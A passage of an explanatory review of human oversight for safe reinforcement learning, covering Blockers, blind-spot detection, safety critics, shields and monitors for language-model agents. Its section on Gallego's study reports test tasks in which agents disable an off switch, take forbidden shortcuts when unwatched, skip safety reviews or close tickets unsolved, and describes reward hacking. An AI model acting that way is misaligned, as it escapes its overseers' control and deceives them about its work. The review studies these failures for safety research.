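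In the last case the person knows about the well and blocks every approach to it, but the robot only comes from the north, in daylight. A week later it comes from the south at dusk, and the Blocker doesn't recognise the scene. All the labels were correct, but the training data lacked variety, and 1,000 more afternoons of approaches from the north might not add it. The Road Runner failure looks mostly like this, except that the student had something to gain from finding the unfamiliar approach.

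Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *Q-OIL* on how good human labels are in practice. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all, and scored each action with a value function from a separately trained expert program. By that measure, the arm's action when someone stepped in was about as good as its actions at other times. The difference was that the arm had stopped making progress over the steps before someone stepped in.

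Teegavarapu and colleagues compared simple rules for predicting when people would intervene. The best one, based on stalled progress, flagged 61% of the steps on which people were in control, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on bad individual actions did worse, at 45% and 11%. A Blocker that looks at only one state and one action would have trouble detecting stalled progress. The corrections were also not very reliable. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the arm further from its goal.

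These people were looking for failure and slow progress, though, not for danger. The two overseers in the Atari study watched for a single, clearly defined event. Labels of that kind probably contain fewer errors, but their Road Runner labels still needed correcting.

### Catastrophes avoidable at the last moment

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the student can still avert it just before it happens. In Pong, for example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Losing a point often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier and no move can now reach the ball.

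The experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes because the overseer can prevent these without any skill at the game. The overseer only has to recognise that a catastrophe is imminent and know one action that prevents it. To prevent catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to spot a mistake while it could still be corrected, and the Blocker would have to learn that foresight from the overseer.

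On the island, any overseer would know to block a step from the beach into the sea, but only one who knows about the wet clay at C5 would block a step onto it. We can learn little about hazards like the clay from the zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. Saunders and colleagues note that driving has both obvious hazards and ones that an overseer needs specific knowledge to recognize.

Monitors for AI agents that use language models also have to intervene in time to prevent harm. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) marked the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. Three monitors had not intervened by then in 18.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 22.2% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 21.7% (their own StepSafe-8B) of unsafe runs.

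### Checking the next few steps in a model

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended HIRL to catastrophes that cannot be avoided at the last moment. The student learns a model of how its environment behaves. Before each action, the program uses this model to simulate the student's next few steps, and a group of four Blockers checks every simulated state. If any state looks too dangerous, a planning program takes over and picks a safer action.

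The person only has to label the obstacle itself, and the simulation determines how early to act. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of a task in which a puck must reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step in both versions.

In the first version, the puck can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once and checking one step ahead is enough. In the second, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step. From top speed it needs about 13 steps to stop and travels roughly 0.16 units while braking. A one-step check covers only the next 0.025 units, so it would detect danger far too late for the puck to stop. Xu and colleagues used a ten-step check, which covers up to 0.25 units and leaves room to brake.

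They compared their method with a version of HIRL that used the same Blockers and planner but did not look ahead. HIRL worked with the puck that could stop at once but not with the slow-braking one. The new method had almost no catastrophes with either puck. In three harder tasks, with a jointed arm and a four-legged walker, it had fewer catastrophes than HIRL, but the number was not as close to zero as with the pucks.

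The oversight took about three hours for the pucks and the arm and five for the walker, at roughly 0.1 seconds per label. To keep catastrophes frequent, Xu and colleagues withheld the penalty during this phase so that the student would not quickly learn to stay away, and they sometimes started the student close to the obstacle. Both measures lower ρ in the labour formula, but the second works only if the hazard's location is already known.

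Looking ahead also relies less on the person and more on the model. A model trained without data on wet clay will fail to predict the slide, however many steps it simulates, just like the shield whose graph had no arrow from C5 to the water. Someone also has to choose how far ahead to look, and Xu and colleagues concede that this takes some understanding of the task.

### Results since 2025

Recent work has mostly tried to make better use of the overseer's time. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, for example, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) displayed a simulated car's predicted path for the next second so that a person could step in before the last moment. Their method also applied each correction to the states the car would have reached next. After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them controlled by the person, the trained program completed 76% of its test drives. The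 best competing method reached 46% and needed 4,900 human-controlled steps. The whole session took 12 minutes. The method assumes that the person always knows the right correction, and the display can only show dangers that the prediction includes.

Another way is to let the overseer do something else until the student asks for help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the expert watches the first two drives. A network learns to predict when the expert would intervene, as the Blocker does, but it then calls the expert instead of replacing them. With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the student completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for an earlier method that asks for help when a state seems unfamiliar or risky.

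This directly reduces the labour in the formula, because the expert no longer has to watch most of the safe driving. Saunders and colleagues considered the idea in 2017, on the strict condition that the rule for calling the person must not miss any new kind of catastrophe. The 2025 experiments don't test that condition. They used a program that the researchers assumed to be correct as the "expert", and measured how well the student drove.

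Other researchers no longer treat human corrections as the right answer. *Q-OIL* gives the student a small bonus for the corrective actions, but the task's own reward ultimately determines what it learns. On real robot arms, this raised success rates by 10 to 50 percentage points and reduced human effort by almost 30%. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that in uncertain situations, it is often better to let the robot explore within safety boundaries than to keep guiding it. That is sensible for learning a task, where a bad correction wastes some time. But a student that treated a warning like "don't touch that cable" as a suggestion to test would be unsafe, and someone still has to set the safety boundaries.

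Automatic overseers have also moved from games to real robots. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained a model to predict failures a few steps ahead and a second policy to steer away from them, then froze both while a robot arm practised three tasks. The failures were ones a person would have to sort out, such as a broken object. They fell by 73.1% on average, and performance rose by 11.3%. The model learned to predict failures from recordings of them, so someone had to think of each kind and record it beforehand.

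*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving in human labour. On five tasks with a real robot arm, its program learns during training when to let the student act and when to hand control to one of two automatic helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards a recorded successful path, and the other follows a plan for the task. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, a leading method in which a human operator makes the corrections. After training, the student succeeded in 269 of 300 test runs (89.67%), compared with 251 of 300 (83.67%) under HIL-SERL.

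The helpers did much of the person's work instead, taking control for more than half of the training steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the helper with the task plan, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. Before training began, an earlier version of the program had learned when to intervene, and it then stayed fixed, as the Blocker did. People had to control the arm for 18.84% of the steps with that version. Lin and colleagues suspect that its fixed recovery behaviour did not cover all the failures the student ran into as it changed.

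In the new version, a person still stands by to override the robot. Most of these overrides came early in training, when the inexperienced student was liable to enter unsafe states.

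## Hazards the student cannot see and demonstrations never approach

The Atari Blocker and the people it learned from saw the same screen, but many students see less than their teachers do. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it cannot tell an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help. Changing the policy would not help much either, because the car would have to pull over for every large white vehicle or for none. It can still learn to recognise situations where it should ask for help.

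### One bad case is enough

Let o be a situation as the student observes it, and π(o) the action its policy picks there. Several real states can produce the same observation. The function A(s, a) equals 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real state s, and 0 if it is acceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call o a *blind spot* if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that looks like o to the student.

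For now, assume that the teacher sees the real state and knows every danger. It labels the student's action "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but the student can only record the label under its observation o, which several real states can produce. One correct "unacceptable" label proves that o is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that o is safe, because each label applies to only one of those states.

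For example, if one in 200 large white vehicles is an ambulance, a car that has passed 100 of these vehicles has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of having passed no ambulances. All its labels would then be "acceptable".

### From unreliable labels to a request for help

The student's missing feature causes misleading "acceptable" labels. A second kind of error arises when the teacher demonstrates the task instead of judging the student. The student then labels the action it would have taken "unacceptable" whenever it differs from the teacher's, which produces false alarms because two different actions can both be acceptable.

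Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the labels using the 1979 Dawid-Skene algorithm. It estimates how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe observations each receive an "unacceptable" label. It starts with the average label for each observation, calculates these rates, uses them to update the probability that each observation is a blind spot, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge.

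Suppose it settles on 10% of observations being blind spots, with "unacceptable" labels 30% of the time for blind spots and 5% of the time for safe observations. If k of an observation's five labels say "unacceptable", the probability that it is a blind spot is

0.1 × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁵⁻ᵏ / (0.1 × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁵⁻ᵏ + 0.9 × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁻ᵏ).

The probability that an observation is unsafe is about 2% for k = 0, 16% for k = 1 and 62% for k = 2. A majority vote would classify all three observations as safe. If the teacher judges the student's own actions, the rate of "unacceptable" labels on safe observations falls from 5% to zero, so a single "unacceptable" label raises the probability to 100%.

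Next, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) learns to predict blind spots in unlabelled situations. It can use only features the student has, so it can predict a blind spot only if the blind spot correlates with something the student can observe. Ambulances, for instance, tend to be large and white, but the classifier could not recognise one that looked exactly like an ordinary small car.

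Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier can be right most of the time by calling everything safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common in training. This inflates the classifier's estimates of danger, so they use held-out data to choose a threshold at which the share of observations above it matches the Dawid-Skene estimate of how common blind spots are. The student asks the teacher what to do whenever an observation scores above the threshold. This method gives no guarantee about the dangers it misses, and a needless question counts as heavily as a mistake unless someone lowers the threshold.

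### A skilled teacher leaves no data about danger

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two games, with a program as the teacher. In *Catcher*, a paddle catches falling fruit. All fruit is good in the simulator, but some is bad in the "real" version, and the student cannot tell which. It loses 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit. In *FlappyBird*, a bird flies between pipes. The real version has copper pipes that look like steel ones to the student, and it loses 100 points for flying high near them.

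They compared several kinds of feedback:

- With *corrections*, the student plays while the teacher watches and stops unacceptable actions.
- With *demonstrations*, the teacher plays and the student notes where it would have acted differently.
- With *reviewed demonstrations*, the teacher also goes through those differences and says which of the student's actions would have been unacceptable.

As a benchmark, the researchers also had the teacher judge the student's actions in randomly chosen states, though they consider this unrealistic with a human teacher. The results below are for a lenient teacher, which in Catcher objected only to the worst 5% of possible mistakes. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of blind spots found, with 1 being perfect.

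| Feedback | Catcher: F1, seen states | Catcher: F1, unseen states | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | 0.825 | 0.700 | – | – |
| Corrections | 0.636 | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.209 | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.084 | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
| None, never asks | – | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | – | – | 13 | 100% |

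Reviewing the demonstrations made things worse, even though the review only removes false alarms. A skilled player moves away from a bad fruit early, so the demonstrations show bad fruit only from a distance, and the student would have moved towards it instead. On review, the lenient teacher correctly says that one step towards a distant fruit is acceptable. The student therefore takes that step without asking, and then another, until it reaches states that no demonstration covers. It has no cue to ask there, and it ends up under the fruit.

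Without the review, the student treats every disagreement as dangerous. These false alarms protect it, because it asks for help while the fruit is still far away and the teacher steers it clear. Much the same happened in FlappyBird, where the review marked the early part of the approach as safe and the student then flew high. It is less clear why the student with the review did worse than one that never asked, and the gap may be due to chance.

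The three kinds of feedback scored about the same in Catcher (0.476 to 0.487 on seen states) when the teacher was strict and accepted only the best action. Almost any disagreement was then unacceptable, so the review had little to remove.

With a lenient teacher, corrections work better than demonstrations because the data come from places the student goes. But corrections also miss the worst states. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* that the overseer turns the student away before it reaches them, so nobody labels them. A student that later starts an episode of the game near a bad fruit gets no warning. Letting the student play uncorrected while it collected labels gave a better model of its blind spots, but outside a game this would mean allowing the accidents.

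Instead, they had the program learn the game's dynamics from the corrected runs. It then copied each "unacceptable" label to the states the student would have reached a few steps later, much as Cai and colleagues' 2025 driving method did with human corrections. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the student play uncorrected. The method can also put warnings on safe states, which leads to some needless questions.

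A less skilled teacher can also make blind spots easier to find, but the student may still perform worse. When the demonstrator picked any acceptable action at random instead of the best one, Dawid-Skene's accuracy in Catcher rose from 48% to 93%, because the labels for safe states and blind spots became easier to separate. But the student's reward fell from 45 to −10, because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were. This raised the threshold for asking for help, so the student asked 15% of the time instead of 29%. Using a small amount of expert data to estimate how common they were recovered much of the loss. Accuracy at finding blind spots is therefore weak evidence that the student will act safely.

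These teachers were programs that answered instantly, and the 2020 paper leaves tests with real people to future work. But recordings of people operating robots show the same gap. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of such recordings, and found that only 3.68% of episodes contained a recovery from trouble. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that people who assemble robot datasets often discard failures and near-failures, or label them only coarsely.

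Hu and colleagues deliberately collected the missing data. When failure looked imminent, an operator took over, moved the robot back to a familiar position and then completed the step. Trained on five hours of data that included these recoveries, a robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The two systems differed in other ways, but Hu and colleagues also compared their method with demonstrations alone and found that it needed at most half as much data.

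Fumbling a shirt is harmless, so an operator can wait until the robot is already in trouble before intervening. When failure would be dangerous, someone may have to create examples of it artificially. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes altering successful recordings inside a learned simulator until they go wrong. This can add failures that the simulator can produce, but a simulator without ambulances would still not produce a collision with one.

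### When the teacher has blind spots too

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the teacher sees everything. In its example, a car has practised around trucks but never met an ambulance. The person teaching it recognises ambulances but is uncomfortable around trucks and avoids roads that have them. The car's sensors can pick up signs of an ambulance, but it learned to ignore them because they made no difference in the simulator.

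The method compares the student with the person demonstrating to look for blind spots in both. It first fits a simple model to predict the person's actions in demonstrations, and identifies which features the model needs that the student doesn't use. If the person and the student would act differently when one of these features is present, the method labels this a student blind spot. If they would act differently when none is present, it attributes the difference to human error.

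The student knows how good each action is in the simulator. The method predicts what the person would do in each simulator state and labels the state a blind spot for the person if that action would be much worse than the student's.

Two classifiers then estimate the probability of a blind spot for the student, pₛ, and for the person, pₕ. If pₛ ≤ pₕ, the student acts, and otherwise the person does. In a version of the game Catcher and on a simulated highway, again with a program in the human's role, this rule did better than the student or the program alone, and almost as well as a rule that had learned the best hand-offs by trial and error in the real environment.

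In the highway test, the trees were green in the simulator and red outside it. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues skipped feature selection, the method treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the person control.

We can try the rule on the small island, with a metal detector for the robot and the overhead camera for the teacher. If the classifiers work as intended, this is what happens:

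| Hazard | Robot knows | Teacher knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | yes | yes | Either can act safely |
| Cable at D3 | yes | no | The robot keeps control and goes round |
| Wet clay at C5 | no | yes | The teacher takes over and goes round |
| Well at C4 | no | no | Whoever has control may walk into it |

The method finds blind spots through disagreement, and the robot and the teacher agree that C4 is fine. Neither gets a blind-spot label there, so both estimates can be low, and on a tie the robot acts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say plainly that they do not handle shared blind spots. To estimate how common each kind of blind spot is, they assume that

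(student blind) + (person blind) + (neither blind) = 1,

which leaves no share for states where both are blind. The Catcher test reflects this. The student had practised only with small fruit and the person only with blue fruit. The listed blind spots are large blue fruit for the student and small red fruit for the person. Large red fruit, which would have been new to both, is on neither list.

The rule also always gives control to someone, so the student would act even if pₛ were 90% and pₕ were 95%. Stopping whenever both estimates are high would fix that, if stopping is safe, but it would not help with the well.

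A third party can sometimes find a teacher's blind spots from the teacher's mistakes. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, had people prepare dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. A program used a record of each person's actions and errors to infer which ingredients that person could not identify, treating consistent mistakes as blind spots and the rest as carelessness. It identified exactly the right ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Separating blind spots from carelessness matters because a label on the jar would help someone who can't tell salt from sugar, whereas more care would not. But the program had to be given the true contents of the kitchen and the correct actions, so it could not have detected a cook's mistake if that information contained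 the same mistake.

### How often humans and AI miss the same things

Experiments from 2026 measured this overlap with real people and language models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave both the same 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer of three people and compared it with that of Sonnet, a model from Anthropic:

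| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the person would be right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone and 62.5% for people alone. The remaining 22.0%, which both got wrong, correspond to the hazards that the student cannot see and demonstrations never approach. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only about 13% (0.347 × 0.375), so they share many more errors than chance would produce. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models found hard, so these percentages don't carry over to ordinary work.

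A second AI model was less useful than a person. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than either model's did with people's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the related argument that an imperfect hazard spotter can still add a lot of safety if it misses different hazards than the human does, and that the errors they share are the most dangerous.

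Nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell whom to trust on these questions. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even with the best hand-off rule for each, picked in hindsight, the pairs performed on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone, partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The car that drives past an ambulance has the same problem, because it is confident in its mistake and so has no reason to ask for help.

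Working together can also make a person's and a model's blind spots more alike. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who first saw Sonnet's three most likely answers were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. People who had seen Sonnet's suggestions also recognised 81.2% of a set of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents as unsafe, compared with 89.7% for people working alone.

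## Learning danger from warnings and near-misses

Some students learn what is dangerous from warnings they receive as they act. These may come from a teacher, who flags an action or takes over the controls, or from the environment, as when a robot's bumper detects a collision. A teacher can only warn about dangers they recognise, while a bumper can detect collisions with obstacles nobody had listed as dangers, but only after the robot has hit them.

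### Ten tasks and one bit

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested how little information a warning needs to contain. A language model plans a complete sequence of actions, which a program then carries out. For each action, a *danger oracle* returns 1 if the action was dangerous and 0 otherwise, with no reason or measure of severity. The model also sees the task's ordinary reward.

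In Gallego's method, EPO-Safe, the model makes a few attempts and then reviews its plans, rewards and warnings. It forms hypotheses about what set off the warnings and writes up to ten rules, which become part of its instructions for the next round. The model's weights never change and nothing else carries over between rounds, so the rules contain everything it has learned.

Five of the ten tasks are grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and the other five are text tasks based on office and software jobs with matching dangers. The task descriptions explain how everything works but never mention safety. Each run had three rounds, with three episodes per round in the grids and five in the text tasks. The table shows the median number of dangerous actions the oracle flagged in the final round, across three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the "reward only" version, the model wrote rules without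 receiving warnings. In the "no reflection" version, it kept its original instructions.

| Task | Hidden danger | With warnings | Reward only | No reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Off Switch | Disabling an off switch | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when unwatched | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Boat Race | Going round the track the wrong way | 0 | 45 | 0 |
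| Whisky & Gold | Taking an item that randomises later moves | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Database migration | Overwriting data irreversibly | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Deployment | Skipping a safety review | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Compliance review | Skimming documents | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Support tickets | Closing tickets without solving them | 0 | 16 | 50 |
| Coding plugin | Using a plugin that corrupts later work | 0 | 0 | 5 |

According to Gallego, the agent learned to behave safely within 5 to 15 episodes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would need thousands of training steps. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did about as well, although one of its Boat Race runs ended with 26 warnings.

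Some of the rules were more informative than the warnings behind them. In Side Effects, the model worked out that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous but entering from the west was safe. In Off Switch, it wrote that square B was a hazard. Gallego counts both as correct reasoning, but the second rule omits the fact that stepping on B disables the off switch, so an agent with this rule might still disable the switch in some other way.

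Gallego argues that someone who can build the oracle may still be unable to write the rules, because the oracle has the easier job. A person can see that a push did damage without working out that its direction mattered, or what the agent should have done instead. That seems right for hazards the person can recognise. In these experiments, though, a program computed the warnings from the hidden score that defined danger, so the agent never learned from a teacher with an incomplete list of dangers.

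### Reflecting on reward alone

Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone "actively degrades safety". The table clearly supports this only for Boat Race, where an initially safe agent took 30 dangerous actions in the second round and 45 in the third. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, which is a little odd because the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5. Compared with no reflection, reward-only reflection led to more dangerous actions in three tasks, fewer in five and the same number in two.

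A better explanation for most of the results is that the agent learns about a danger from reward when the danger also lowers the reward. The item in Whisky & Gold makes the agent lose control and usually fail the task, so the agent learns to avoid it without warnings. Overwriting a database earns a small bonus for speed, but the visible reward does not include the lost data. In cases like this, the agent needs a separate warning.

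### False warnings and missing ones

Gallego also tested false warnings in the five grids by having the oracle flag each safe step with probability p. The model learned that warnings might be unreliable, but not how often they would be wrong. At p = 0.5, the average safety score was only 15% lower than with a perfect oracle.

Two serious failures are not visible in that average. In Side Effects, the score fell from 43 to 35 once p reached 0.1, and in Absent Supervisor, it fell from 41 to 17 at p = 0.2. Both lower scores match those of the unsafe route, so the agent had probably gone back to unsafe behaviour. In Boat Race, the agent went the wrong way at p = 0.05 but not at higher values. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings confuse the model while many make it suspicious, but with so few runs this could also be chance.

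Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to be worse than false ones. The model can discard a false warning after comparing it with other episodes, but it has nothing to compare when a warning is missed.

The reward-only version does offer a crude test. After every episode, the program told the model that there had been no safety warnings, even when the oracle had detected danger. In effect, the model had a teacher that missed everything. (This also makes the comparison less clean, since false reassurance may do more harm than silence.)

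Absent Supervisor contains a smaller test, apparently by accident. The oracle flags the forbidden square only when the hidden score is lower than the visible reward. When the supervisor is present, the visible reward already includes the penalty, so the oracle gives no warning. Gallego writes that the agent got the safe score of 41 with both models, but the results table shows a median of 25 for Sonnet. Assuming the agent always took either the safe route or the shortcut, we can infer what happened in the final round of each of the three runs. In one, it avoided the square in all three episodes. In another, it crossed the square every time and received one warning. In the third, it crossed the square twice and received no warnings. The median of zero warnings therefore does not mean that the agent was safe.

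### Fear of the last few steps

EPO-Safe relies on a language model that can read about an accident and guess the cause. Earlier students had to use simpler methods to work back from an accident to its cause. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) aims to prevent the catastrophic forgetting that also affected the Pong students. This happens because a student that avoids disasters soon has none left in its recent experience. Large penalties don't solve the problem, because the student forgets those too.

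The method adds a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts whether a state will lead to catastrophe within k steps, where k is the *fear radius*. After a catastrophe, the program stores the preceding k states in a permanent danger collection and the earlier states of the episode in a safe collection. It then trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from each collection, even when catastrophes have become rare.

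The student learns a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Ordinarily, it adjusts this towards the reward r plus the value of the best next action. With intrinsic fear, the target becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where s′ is the next state, F(s′) is the predicted probability of catastrophe and λ sets the strength of the fear.

In one test, a player earned more reward the higher it stood on a hill, but fell off if it went past the top. A standard DQN learned to stop in time, but gradually shifted to always walking uphill and kept falling. With a fear radius of five, every student stopped falling within 14 runs.

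The radius has to be long enough for the student to change course. In a task where the student balances a pole on a cart, some students with a short radius kept failing because their fear models predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. But a long radius also marks harmless states as dangerous if the student passed through them on its way to an accident.

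If the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, a student trained with an accurate fear model provably loses at most λε in average reward, where λ is the weight of the fear penalty. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method requires only that someone can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, which takes much less knowledge than listing the dangers. However, the student has to cause the first catastrophe to learn anything about it.

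### Passing risk back down a corridor

A *safety critic* does without the fixed radius. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to harm at any later time, and it does this by passing the probability back from one state to the one before. The version in Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), *Learning to be Safe*, uses the equation

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here Q measures danger instead of reward. I(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, a′ is the action the student would take in s′, and E averages over the possible outcomes. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the estimate slightly for each step between the action and the harm.

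Take a corridor of four squares with a pit at the end:

```
[1] → [2] → [3] → [4: pit]
```

Squares 1 to 3 each have a side door, through which the student can leave safely. Suppose it goes forward half the time and leaves half the time, and γ = 0.9. The pit has a danger value of 1 and leaving has a value of 0. The value of going forward is then:

- from square 3: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- from square 2: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405
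- from square 1: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.405 + 0.5 × 0) ≈ 0.182

The critic does not learn these values all at once. If they all start at zero and the program updates every square together, the danger moves back one square per update:

| Update | Forward from 1 | Forward from 2 | Forward from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0 | 0.405 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.182 | 0.405 | 0.9 |

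The true probability of ending up in the pit after going forward from square 1 is 25%, so discounting underestimates distant danger. If nobody has marked square 4 as unsafe, I(4) is 0 and every value stays at zero, no matter how many students fall in.

Suppose the program blocks any action with a value above 0.3, which rules out going forward from squares 2 and 3. A student that cannot go forward from square 3 will always leave by the door there, so stepping from 2 to 3 is now harmless. A critic trained on unrestricted students therefore overestimates the danger of some actions once others are blocked. To avoid this, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on the behaviour of a student whose actions it already restricts.

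They also let the student practise somewhere that failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, before it learns the real task. All their tests were simulated. A student that had to get past two lava pits fell in about 1% of the time while learning the second task. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, and roughly three times as often without the critic. With the critic, a robot hand dropped a cube less often than under any other method, but it was worse at turning the cube than a hand without the critic.

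Their safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exact, that every safe state has a safe action, and that practice covers every state and action the student meets later. It also assumes that any single step that can lead to an unsafe state does so with a probability above some minimum. On the small island, wet clay violates the assumption about safe actions, and a well that was missing from the practice ground violates the one about coverage. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that learned safety programs can confidently classify risky situations outside their training data as safe.

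### Rewards from interventions

A teacher's rescue is a near-miss, and a student can learn from it without any other reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, so the student learns to avoid behavior that makes the teacher step in.

A learner can benefit from a teacher's interventions even when the corrections themselves are poor. For example, a safety driver might slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake late, while a car that learned to avoid the intervention could keep its distance. In simulated tasks, RLIF, which learns to avoid interventions, did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, a family of methods that imitate the teacher's corrections.

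The teacher has to intervene at informative times. Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to step in when the student does something bad. The people supervising a robot arm in the *Q-OIL* study met this assumption only loosely, because the arm's actions when they took over were about as good as its other actions. RLIF can cope with some delay, because reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps, much as a safety critic does. This doesn't help if the teacher never intervenes, because the student then receives no penalty.

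On the island, this could make the unmarked well attractive. Suppose a nervous teacher picks up the robot on one in ten trips along the beach but never intervenes near C4. The beach route then earns −0.1 on average, while a trip that ends in the well earns 0. If nobody records the fall as an intervention, the student should learn to prefer the well. This follows from the reward rule, not from an experiment. Adding a reward for reaching the goal would help, but the student would still treat a lack of intervention as a sign of safety.

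### How much harm comes first

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024; final version published in 2025) describes ADVICE, a shield that uses warnings from the environment. The only signal it needs is whether an episode ended in success or in failure, such as a collision, so nobody has to supply a map of the hazards or a cost for each step.

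The student first explores for 1,000 episodes without protection. The program labels an action unsafe if it led directly to a failed ending and safe if it led to success. It also labels the first action of each episode safe and ignores the actions in between. A network then learns to place similar cases close together. When the student proposes an action, the shield checks the five most similar labelled cases and, by default, allows the action if at least four were safe. The shield becomes stricter when recent failures rise unusually high and more lenient when they fall.

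In simulated driving tasks, ADVICE reduced safety violations by about 50% compared with leading alternatives. But the main graphs begin at episode 1,000, after the unprotected phase. If a student would otherwise crash at a constant rate for 2,000 episodes, a shield that halves the rate after episode 1,000 prevents only 25% of the crashes. Even so, Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE eventually had fewer violations than a method that applied its safety penalty from the start. They also reused a shield from one set of tasks in a similar set, where it cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes.

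ADVICE labels only the final action before a failure, so it has trouble with hazards like wet clay. After enough accidents it would classify every move from C5 as unsafe, but the step onto C5 would not get an unsafe label. Once the robot is on the clay, the shield finds no safe alternative, so it lets the student's original action go ahead. A safety critic could learn to block the step onto the clay, because it also assigns risk to earlier actions that lead to a failure.

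*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (November 2026) compared a critic trained in advance with one that learned during training. In the experiment, a simulated driver had to avoid a military zone, and a school during school hours. The critic that learned during training reduced total violations by 87% and 83% compared with the two other methods that reliably solved the task. With the critic trained in advance, violations were close to zero. Much of the harm that remained when the critic learned during training therefore came from having to learn what was dangerous, although the advance training needed examples of danger too.

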